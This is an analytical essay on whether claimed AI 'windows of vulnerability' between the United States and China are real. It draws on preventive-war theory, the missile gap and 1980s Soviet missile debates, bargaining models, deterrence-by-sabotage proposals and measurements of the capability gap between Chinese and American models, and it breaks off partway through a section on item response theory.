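# How to tell whether a claimed AI window of vulnerability is real

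## What a window of vulnerability is and what the AI version claims

In international relations, a window of vulnerability is a period in which a state's relative power is about to fall, so that acting now looks better than acting later. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power, and Japanese, German and American officials reasoned the same way in the twentieth century. In recent years, researchers, company executives and politicians have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence, mostly to the competition between the United States and China. Some argue that the United States will lose its lead in AI unless it acts soon. Others expect the leading country to pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up, which would give its rivals a reason to act first.

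### Windows and the preventive motive

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, set out the theory in *Causes of War* (1999). He uses "window" for a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability, in his narrower sense, is a growing weakness in defence. A single period can be both, as it was for Japan in 1941. Japan briefly had the stronger navy in the Pacific, but a far larger American building programme would overturn that balance between 1942 and 1944. After the American oil embargo of July 1941, Japan also had only enough oil for two years at most. Its leaders saw a chance to win that would soon be gone, after which Japan would be helpless.

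A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power, while a preemptive attack is meant to forestall a strike that seems imminent. The two fears need different remedies. Better warning systems calm a government that fears a surprise attack next week, but they don't help one that fears being weaker than its rivals in five years.

Jack Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that the strength of the preventive motive depends on four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win a war now with acceptable losses. The decline is relative, so a state that grows stronger every year can still have the motive if its rival grows faster. Weak states seldom act on it because they have little chance of winning. A declining state can also look for allies or rebuild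 its industry instead of attacking, though Levy suspected that great powers are reluctant to trust allies with their long-term security.

Van Evera treats the incentive as one-sided, because the declining state wants the war early and the rising state wants it late. Levy disagrees and argues that both governments can believe they are declining if one misreads the trend or if they measure power differently. He suggests that in 1941 Japan feared for its regional superiority while the United States feared for its global position. Something similar could happen with AI, since Washington and Beijing may not agree on which measure of the lead counts.

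A change in relative strength does not always open a window. Van Evera gives the example of two states whose ratio of forces moves from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can conquer with less than a 2:1 advantage, the shift reverses who can conquer whom, and the window is large. If an attacker needs 3:1, neither state can conquer the other before or after the shift, so there is no window. Similarly, a gap between two countries' AI models matters to the extent that it changes what one country can do to the other.

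Van Evera concludes from the historical record that windows are "far more common in the minds of leaders than in reality". He counts Germany in 1914, the Confederacy in 1861 and France in 1792 and 1870 among the states that went to war over windows that did not exist or were too small to exploit. Preventive war did benefit Japan in 1904 and Israel in 1967. His conclusion is a historian's judgement, not a measured rate. He infers the size of a window largely from how the attacker fared, and a list of wars leaves out most of the governments that saw a window and did not attack.

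Van Evera does examine one such government. American defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, which gave the United States a large but temporary superiority over the Soviet Union. American policy hardened, and President Eisenhower briefly wondered whether to start a war while the odds were good. Van Evera argues that he decided against it partly because war looked costly and because American superiority would fade into parity, not inferiority.

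The Japanese case is hard to reduce to a simple rule because Japan's leaders correctly foresaw that their relative power was about to fall but mistakenly believed that attacking would leave them better off.

### Some terms from AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it requires specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Training sets a model's parameters, also called weights, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which a developer that is behind can do without access to the stronger model's weights.

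The lag is how long the rival takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. Diffusion is the spread of methods and capabilities from the developer that had them first to everyone else.

### The overtaking claim

The overtaking claim is that the leader in AI is about to lose its lead and must act while it is ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed version of this claim in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*. He expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead by default, with better algorithms that might be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing the algorithms. He argued that electric power would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and that in the previous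 decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key methods, or the finished models, almost at will. He called for tighter security and a determined American effort to stay ahead, and did not propose attacking anyone.

Politicians have made looser versions of the claim. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a critique of the whole idea, quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of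 cognitive work. Statements like Schumer's describe the consequences of falling behind but give no date, so there is no window to test.

### The runaway claim

The runaway claim is that the leader in AI will soon be impossible to catch, so the rival must act before that happens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning of those who hold this view. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the supply of human researchers no longer limits progress. Better systems then produce still better ones, and faster, so any gap between the leader and the rest widens. A developer that reaches this point slightly before its rivals ends up far ahead and uses its lead to build weapons that nobody else can match. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and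 to keep that position.

Aschenbrenner holds this view too. If AI progress becomes explosive, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate systems of roughly human ability from systems well beyond it. If progress is slower, he thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task) could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technical edge over Iraq in the Gulf War.

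Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated the same idea early and bluntly. Its investor pitch deck, which TechCrunch reported on and Amadori and colleagues quote, predicted that companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote more cautiously that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". The deck was meant to raise money and made a claim about companies, whereas Amodei was writing about a coalition of states. Because the deck named specific years, the state of competition at the end of 2026 is direct evidence about its prediction.

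Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue from the leader's side, while other writers consider the rival's. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, reason that if superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to letting the project finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think such a war is especially plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Van Evera found the same problem in older cases, where declining states put little trust in promises they would soon be unable to enforce. The arguments about AI are deduced from assumed motives, though, and do not show that any government has come to prefer an attack.

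Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use a rival's motive to attack early as a deterrent. They warn that the mere pursuit of an AI "superweapon" could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes", and recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model or, at the extreme, by physical strikes on data centres. This expectation is meant to deter states from making the bid. For stability, they recommend clear ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities and some openness about the work done inside them. They also believe that the threat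 already exists, because sabotage is relatively easy. Whether or not it would work, the proposal changes one of Levy's four expectations. Covert sabotage demands far less of a state than war does, and Levy noted that a limited preventive attack carries fewer risks, so governments may undertake one without believing that war is inevitable.

### The sceptics

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, deny that the competition has a finish line. Knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, public access to models, researchers who change jobs, and espionage, so when the leader speeds up, its followers often do too. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese developer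 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technical leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on heavy investment, industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that nobody has fully written down, while AI methods spread more easily. The two also doubt that AI systems improving themselves would produce a lasting lead, since that would require exponential growth and most technologies show diminishing returns. Limits on hardware and electricity would slow the leader, and a rival that entered the same cycle later would soon catch up.

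One quick imitation is weak evidence that rivals can generally imitate quickly, and a four-month lag won't reassure anyone who thinks months could be decisive. The two camps disagree less about the length of the lag than about how much the leader can gain during it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or will. They first grant all four and argue that racing is still a bad bet because it makes catastrophes more likely. Then they question whether AGI would give a decisive advantage and whether others are racing. In 2025 they did not think a race had begun, and they argued that a country that starts one makes its opponents more likely to join. If AI gives nobody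 a decisive advantage, they add, losing is much less frightening, because the winner cannot dominate everyone else and the losers may catch up. This argument weakens both window claims, because it gives the leader less reason to fear being passed and the rival less reason to strike.

A broader group of sceptics expects less from the technology itself. They think AI will take over much of the work people now do but will not give one country weapons that prevail over all the others. Amadori and colleagues call this position the replacement doctrine.

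### Four links in each claim

Both claims are true only if one side has, or will have, a lead in AI models that lasts and that it can convert into military or economic power. They also hold only if acting now is better than waiting.

| Link | Overtaking claim: the leader must act | Runaway claim: the rival must act |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The rival is about to pass the leader | The leader is about to pull out of reach |
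| Duration | The rival will then stay ahead | The lead will hold or grow |
| Conversion | The rival's lead will become power that endangers the former leader | The lead will become a decisive strategic advantage |
| Timing | The leader can prevent this now at acceptable cost, and will be less able to later | The rival can stop the leader now, and will be unable to later |

The claim is true only if every link holds. Someone who gave each of the four links a 70 percent chance, given that the ones before it hold, would give the whole claim about 24 percent. Japan in 1941 had a strong case on the first three links but failed on the fourth, timing. The proposed action also matters, because tighter security at a laboratory may be worthwhile even if the claim is probably false, but an attack on another country's data centres is not.

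Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military capability, because if capability improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep pace. For the runaway claim to hold, the rival must also see the leap coming early enough to stop it, but a more abrupt leap is likely to give the rival less warning.

If followers pick up new methods within months, as DeepSeek did after o1, the leader's advantage is short-lived. That supports the overtaking claim, which says the lead is about to be lost, and undercuts the runaway claim, which needs the lead to last. Slow diffusion would do the reverse. It is therefore inconsistent to cite R1 as proof both that China is about to win and that whoever leads will soon be unreachable.

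Fast diffusion only partly supports even the overtaking claim. Imitation lets a rival catch up with the leader but not pass it, and the former leader can imitate in turn. Arbel and Tokson note that Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1 appeared. Fast diffusion therefore makes it more likely that the American lead will shrink and less likely that a Chinese lead would last. This suggests rough parity, which is what American officials expected in the early 1950s when they decided against preventive war. To get ahead and stay ahead, China would need something harder to copy, such as more compute.

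Aschenbrenner's two claims are consistent because they apply to different periods. He expects secrets to leak and rivals to catch up until AI systems take over AI research, and a lead to compound after that. R1 was released in the earlier period, so it is weak evidence about the later one, when a follower might have the leader's methods and still fall further behind.

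## How to test a claimed window, with the missile gap as an example

A warning about a window becomes testable once it has dates and quantities. For example, the overtaking claim could be stated as four predictions, one for each of the four links, and each could turn out to be false. By the end of 2028, the best Chinese model will beat the best American one on an agreed set of private benchmarks (tests whose questions are kept secret so that developers cannot train on them). Chinese models will then stay ahead for at least two years. In that time, China will field a military capability that the United States cannot counter. A particular American measure would prevent all this if the government took it in 2027, but not if it waited until 2029.

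The next step, before looking at the evidence, is to write down what would refute each link. The gap link fails if the best Chinese model is still behind at the end of 2028. The duration link fails if an American developer retakes first place within a few months. The conversion link fails if China leads for two years and the military balance does not change. The timing link fails if the measure would barely slow China down, or would work just as well later. Without such a list, a believer can fit almost any news to the claim, taking a strong Chinese release as a sign that China is catching up and a weak one as a sign that it is hiding its best work.

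The most decisive observations tend to come after the decision. Someone choosing a policy in 2027 cannot wait to see who leads in 2030, so the test also needs earlier signs, which vary widely in strength.

### How much an observation should count

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, however dramatic it looks.

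Van Evera named the common cases in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. A smoking gun strongly confirms a claim, but its absence does little to refute it. A straw in the wind makes a claim slightly more or less likely. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Test and AI example | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if observed | Ratio if not observed |
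|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the leader's progress speeds up once AI does most of its research (runaway claim) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun: a model trained on Chinese-made chips beats every American model on several private benchmarks (overtaking claim) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Straw in the wind: a Chinese developer announces that it has beaten an American model on a public test (overtaking claim) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

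The hoop example shows why meeting a necessary condition can be weak evidence. If AI took over most of the leader's research and the leader's progress did not speed up at all, that would be strong evidence against the runaway claim. But if the leader's progress did speed up, the rival's might be speeding up equally, and then the lead would not grow.

Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Someone who gives a link a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes these to 3 to 9, or 25 percent, which is a large increase but still leaves the link probably false. The starting probability is a matter of judgement. Van Evera's finding that real windows are rare is a reason to start low, though AI may differ from his cases.

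Likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are independent. If three unrelated pieces of weak evidence each have a ratio of 1.4, their joint ratio is about 2.7, while three newspaper articles about the same product launch still have a joint ratio of 1.4. Evidence about AI is easy to double-count because one release produces a company announcement, a leaderboard entry and a week of commentary.

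The last step is to multiply the links' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links holding. For example, the gap link might have a probability of 0.8, the next link 0.4 if the gap is real, and the third 0.2 if the first two links hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 6.4 percent. These numbers are again only illustrative, and including the timing link would lower the result further.

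Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made this kind of calculation in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) to estimate whether the threat of sabotage will slow American AI development. He put the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence at about 70 percent. He gave a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The product is about 25 percent.

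The result depends heavily on estimates that few people could defend to within 15 percentage points. Raising each of Delaney's figures by 15 points gives a product of 48 percent, while lowering each by 15 gives 11 percent. The method is also open to bias, because a sceptic can make any claim look improbable by splitting it into more links and giving each a modest probability. An analyst can correct for this by estimating each link's probability on the assumption that the earlier links are true, and by checking whether the claim could come true by some other route. The calculation is most useful for showing which link people disagree about.

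### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The missile gap suits this procedure because people put dates and numbers on it at the time, and declassified documents now show whether they were right. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November the Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might catch American bombers almost defenceless on their bases. Senator John F. Kennedy made a well-specified overtaking claim in August 1958, when he told the Senate that the balance would probably weigh heavily against the United States from 1960 to 1964.

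The quantities came from the intelligence agencies, in a series of secret National Intelligence Estimates.

| Estimate issued | Soviet ICBMs | Date to which the number applies |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | Mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | About 50 to 200, depending on the agency | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | September 1961 |

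In 1961 the Soviet Union actually had about four ICBMs, on launch pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The United States already had dozens, along with missile submarines and some 600 heavy bombers, so the gap was in America's favour.

The estimates were so far out because the early ones mostly described what Soviet factories could produce if the government made missiles an urgent priority. The missile gap claim passed one hoop test in 1957, when Soviet missile tests showed that the country could build an ICBM. But those tests were little guide to how many missiles would follow. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, slow to fuel and hard to hide, and the leadership chose to deploy only a few while its engineers worked on a better one. An estimate of what a government could build is a poor substitute for a count of what it has built, and the same caution applies to forecasts of AI power that start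 from factories or power stations.

Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass-producing missiles were weak evidence at best of a large Soviet force. A leader with hundreds of missiles might boast of them, but one with only four had even more reason to boast. Interests also influenced the American estimates. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

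Photographs settled the matter only once they covered enough of the Soviet Union. U-2 spy planes flew over the country from 1956 to 1960 and found no large deployment of ICBMs. But they had photographed only about 15 percent of it, so believers in the gap could reply that the missiles were somewhere else. When Soviet forces shot down Gary Powers's U-2 in May 1960, he had yet to photograph several planned sites, including Plesetsk.

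A simple calculation shows how much weight the reply deserved. Suppose a large force would have occupied three bases at random locations. A search of 15 percent of the country would miss all three with probability 0.85³, or 61 percent. If there were no bases, the search would certainly find none, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.61. Someone who had put the chance of a gap at 50 percent should have lowered it only to 38 percent. A search of 80 percent of the country would miss all three bases less than 1 percent of the time, and finding nothing should then have lowered the same person's estimate to below 1 percent. Clouds, camouflage and the analysts' knowledge of likely sites (the missile needed a railway) complicate the real case. Even so, finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search has been wider and more thorough.

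The wide search began in August 1960, when the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 further missions had covered much of the area where analysts expected to find bases. The Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who was spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the missile force was small. The estimate of Soviet launchers fell to between 10 and 25 within three months.

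The other links had received much less attention. A Soviet lead in missiles would have created a window only if it had let the Soviet Union destroy American bombers before they took off, and by 1960 the United States kept about a third of its bombers ready to leave within fifteen minutes. As for timing, the sensible measures were those worth having anyway, such as putting bombers on alert and missiles on submarines, where an attacker could not find them. The very large American missile programme of the 1960s is harder to justify by the gap, because it went ahead after the gap had disappeared from the estimates. Many historians count American superiority among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

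### The window of vulnerability around 1980

Two decades later, American strategists argued about a window again, but this time hardly anyone disputed the missile counts. Satellites had been photographing silos for years, and the two governments had exchanged launcher counts for the SALT II arms control treaty of 1979. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its largest missile, the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads. The United States had 1,054 ICBM silos. The SS-18 force alone could carry about 3,000 warheads, more than the 2,108 needed to aim two at each American silo.

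The former official Paul Nitze and other members of the Committee on the Present Danger, an American advocacy group, concluded that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy almost all American ICBMs in a first strike with only part of its own force. The president would be left mainly with submarine missiles, which in those years were too inaccurate to destroy hardened military targets. If he used them against Soviet cities, the remaining Soviet missiles would destroy American cities. Nitze feared that the president would give in, and that because both sides could foresee this, the Soviet Union could win a crisis without firing anything. Ronald Reagan took up the phrase "window of vulnerability" in the 1980 election campaign.

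So the argument was about conversion, which was partly a technical question. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, two warheads per silo leave about 42 of the 1,054 silos intact. If the chance is 50 percent, they leave about 264. Neither government had fired a large salvo over the North Pole, and nobody knew how many of the later warheads the first explosions would disable. The political question was whether any Soviet leader would gamble on a president's surrender when American submarines still carried thousands of warheads.

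In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft pointed out that the Soviet Union could not catch both the silos and the bomber bases by surprise. If it launched ICBMs at both, the bombers would have time to take off. If submarines close to the coast struck the bomber bases first, the explosions would give warning before the ICBMs reached the silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig used the papers of Soviet official Vitalii Kataev to show that the Soviet missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than American intelligence had believed and could not have carried out the feared attack.

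Better counting would have refuted the missile gap in 1958, but it could not have settled the argument of 1980. Some of the debate about AI resembles the 1980 argument. Two analysts may agree to the month on how far behind Chinese models are and still disagree about whether that lag gives anyone power over others.

### When attacking beats bargaining

Even a real and decisive shift in power does not necessarily make attack the better choice, because the two sides could strike a deal. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the standard analysis in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a settlement they both prefer to fighting. If one state would win four wars out of five, it could take roughly four fifths of what is in dispute without the destruction of a war. Fearon argued that such deals fail mainly for two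 reasons. One is private information, since each state knows its own strength best and has reason to exaggerate it. The other is commitment problems, since a state that is about to become stronger can promise to go on sharing generously, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is stronger.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide something worth 1 unit a year. The rising state would win a war now with probability p₁, and from next year onwards with the higher probability p₂. War costs the declining state c. The discount factor δ is the present value of one unit next year, so it is a little below 1. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. As long as the declining state would still keep something after the shift, it attacks now if

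δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is the coming shift in power, slightly discounted. The right side is small when governments care about the future, because the rising state can hand over only one year's concessions before the balance changes. If the declining state expects to lose more than that over all later years, no offer made now can satisfy it.

Robert Powell asked the more general question in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006): when would every possible way of bargaining fail? Write R₁ and R₂ for what the rising state could secure by fighting now and next year, D₁ for what the declining state could secure by fighting now, and V for the value of everything in dispute if nobody fights. In this slightly simplified notation, peaceful bargaining must break down if

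δR₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁)

The right side is what a war now would destroy. Bargaining breaks down when the rising state's power grows by more than this amount in a single period.

Suppose a dispute is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and the discount factor is 0.95. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and a 70 percent chance next year. After subtracting the cost of war, it could secure 20 by fighting now or 60 by fighting next year, while the declining state could secure 60 by fighting now. The rising state's discounted payoff from fighting next year exceeds its payoff from fighting now by 37 (0.95 × 60 − 20). That is more than the 20 the two states would save by avoiding war now (100 − 80), so the declining state does better to attack.

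If the same shift takes ten years, at four percentage points a year, the rising state could secure 24 next year instead of 60. The left side falls to 2.8, far below 20, so the states can reach a deal every year. If the shift is sudden but each side would lose 50 in a war, the rising state could not gain by fighting now, so R₁ is zero. The left side is then 19 and the right side 80, so the states can again reach a deal. The danger comes from a shift that is large and fast and could be prevented with small losses.

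For slow shifts, Fearon's inequality predicts war more readily than Powell's, because Fearon assumes that the rising state makes every offer and keeps all the savings from avoiding war. With the costs in the first example, even a lasting shift of four percentage points would be enough for an attack. The threshold therefore depends on how the two governments would bargain, which nobody can infer from a measure of AI progress.

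The relevant period is the time the states need to renegotiate, and a year is only a convenient unit. Governments often take years to negotiate about weapons, so a six-month leap in AI would count as sudden, while the same advance over two decades might not.

Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that AI makes both of Fearon's problems worse. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting models are. Commitment is harder still, since by definition nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its word. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. One reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to prevent.

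Fearon himself is closer to that reader's view. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a defender can move and hide its weapons and an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike. If Fearon is right, AGI would do little to change who could conquer whom, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival would still be extremely damaging to the attacker. Both points are reasons not to attack, but they carry less weight with a government that does not believe them, and in Fearon's model the declining state's decision depends on its own expectations.

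### Would a preventive attack work?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They consider four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The list resembles Levy's, but Burdette and Demelash assess the likely losses and chances of success separately for sabotage, strikes and full-scale war.

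They analyse three scenarios for preventive military action and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The danger would therefore come more from a leader acting on the overtaking claim than from a rival acting on the runaway claim, though most writing about AI and preventive war describes the latter. One plausible reason for the difference is that a state with a monopoly would know what its systems could do and might use them in the attack, while a state that is behind would have to guess what it was preventing and would face a stronger opponent. These are judgements about situations that have never occurred, so the ranking is more useful than any probability estimate.

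In their analysis, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly and permanently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spent years telling officials how powerful AI may become. In *Import AI 430* (2025), he drew the awkward conclusion from this analysis that officials who believe such warnings may be more willing to attack. Disbelief could therefore keep the peace for a while. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and are unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But it warns that they might risk such a war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could plainly see a rival's AI systems improving themselves at an explosive rate.

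A state's best alternative to attacking may also be better than the theory assumes. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the result and use it more effectively. Wrecking American laboratories would then destroy the research that China hoped to obtain by spying on them.

Researchers disagree about how much damage sabotage could do. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier development depends on fragile chip supply chains, laboratories with lax security, and a few data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground. They can both be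 right, because damaging a single training run is much easier than stopping a country's AI development. An advocate of attack therefore has to say which of the two the plan requires.

Delaney counts an attack as effective if it delays the leader by at least six months. That might change the order of two close competitors, but it would achieve little against a leader several years ahead. An attack can also make the rival more determined. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the raid drove Iraq to begin a determined secret weapons programme where it had previously only drifted towards one. A single case cannot show that preventive strikes usually backfire, but it does show why an estimate of an attack's effect should include the rival's response.

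A rival would also have trouble knowing when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with no obvious moment to strike. He doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress could be reliable enough to justify a war. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the red lines for AI development unclear and impossible to monitor. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise a strike. Delaney adds that a leader could exploit the vagueness by enlarging its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase provoked a response.

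Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. If the side that was ahead in AI misjudged the line, it would find out through minor sabotage before anything worse happened.

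The power grid's survival is weak evidence that vague threats work. Rivals had plenty of other reasons to leave the grid alone, so it would have been nearly as likely to survive if such threats did not work. The proposed line is also hard to monitor. Research that AI carries out alone may take place in the same data centre and use the same amount of electricity as research that people direct with heavy help from AI. An outside government would need inspectors or spies to tell them apart, and Hendrycks and Khoja do recommend inspections and other forms of verification.

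The point about ambiguity is sound for deterrence, since a laboratory may well hold back if it does not know exactly what would provoke a rival. But a rival that means to carry out the threat still has to choose a date. If it attacks too early, it starts a conflict over a danger that might never have appeared, and if it attacks too late, the leader may already be able to defend itself. The timing link has to explain how the rival would choose the date, and ambiguity does not explain that.

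Critics at RAND also question the threat itself. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so if the two losses are about equal, the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a racing state would also have to divert money and time from research to protect its data centres, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Mueller notes that when an attack costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do, even a tiny chance of success makes it worth trying. Sabotage may therefore be common even if it isn't decisive.

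Some American analysts now want the government to work through these problems in advance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise on how the government could keep China from building AGI and when it would have to step in. Stokes includes military strikes on data centres among the options to study, and Wilkins (2026) covered that option under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes also recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, and warns that AGI may emerge without any distinct or observable moment of arrival. An exercise that assumed such a moment would leave out the hardest part of the decision.

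## Measuring how far behind the rival is

Analysts have measured the gap link more often than the other three, and their answers for 2026 differ widely. In April, Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one, according to Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026). The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, put a new Chinese model about eight months behind. In July, after another strong Chinese release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to twelve months. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different quantities and sometimes compare different groups of models.

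### Scores, months and usable ability

A gap in test scores is the difference between two models' results on the same questions. A gap in months is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the rival's best one. A gap in usable ability is the difference in what people can get done with the two models, which also depends on reliability, speed and cost.

Test scores can hide large differences in ability, because a test separates only models for which it is neither too easy nor too hard. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a good model and a much better one may both score 100 percent on a test, and a bad model and a terrible one may both score zero.

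The same lag in months can mean a larger or smaller gap in ability, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps an index of capabilities on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that do not reason at length have gained only 6 points a year. Seven months of progress is worth about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. If the leader speeds up, the gap in ability grows even if the lag stays at seven months, and someone who tested the runaway claim by tracking only the months would miss that growth.

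A model's usefulness often depends on whether it is able enough for a particular job, so one equal to last year's best may be good enough for one job and useless for another. Price matters too, since an organisation with a fixed budget may get more from many copies of a cheap model than from a few copies of the best. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the American model closest to it in price and ability on five of the seven benchmarks where comparison was possible.

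### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is from the same set of results. The AI models take the place of the students and the benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures.

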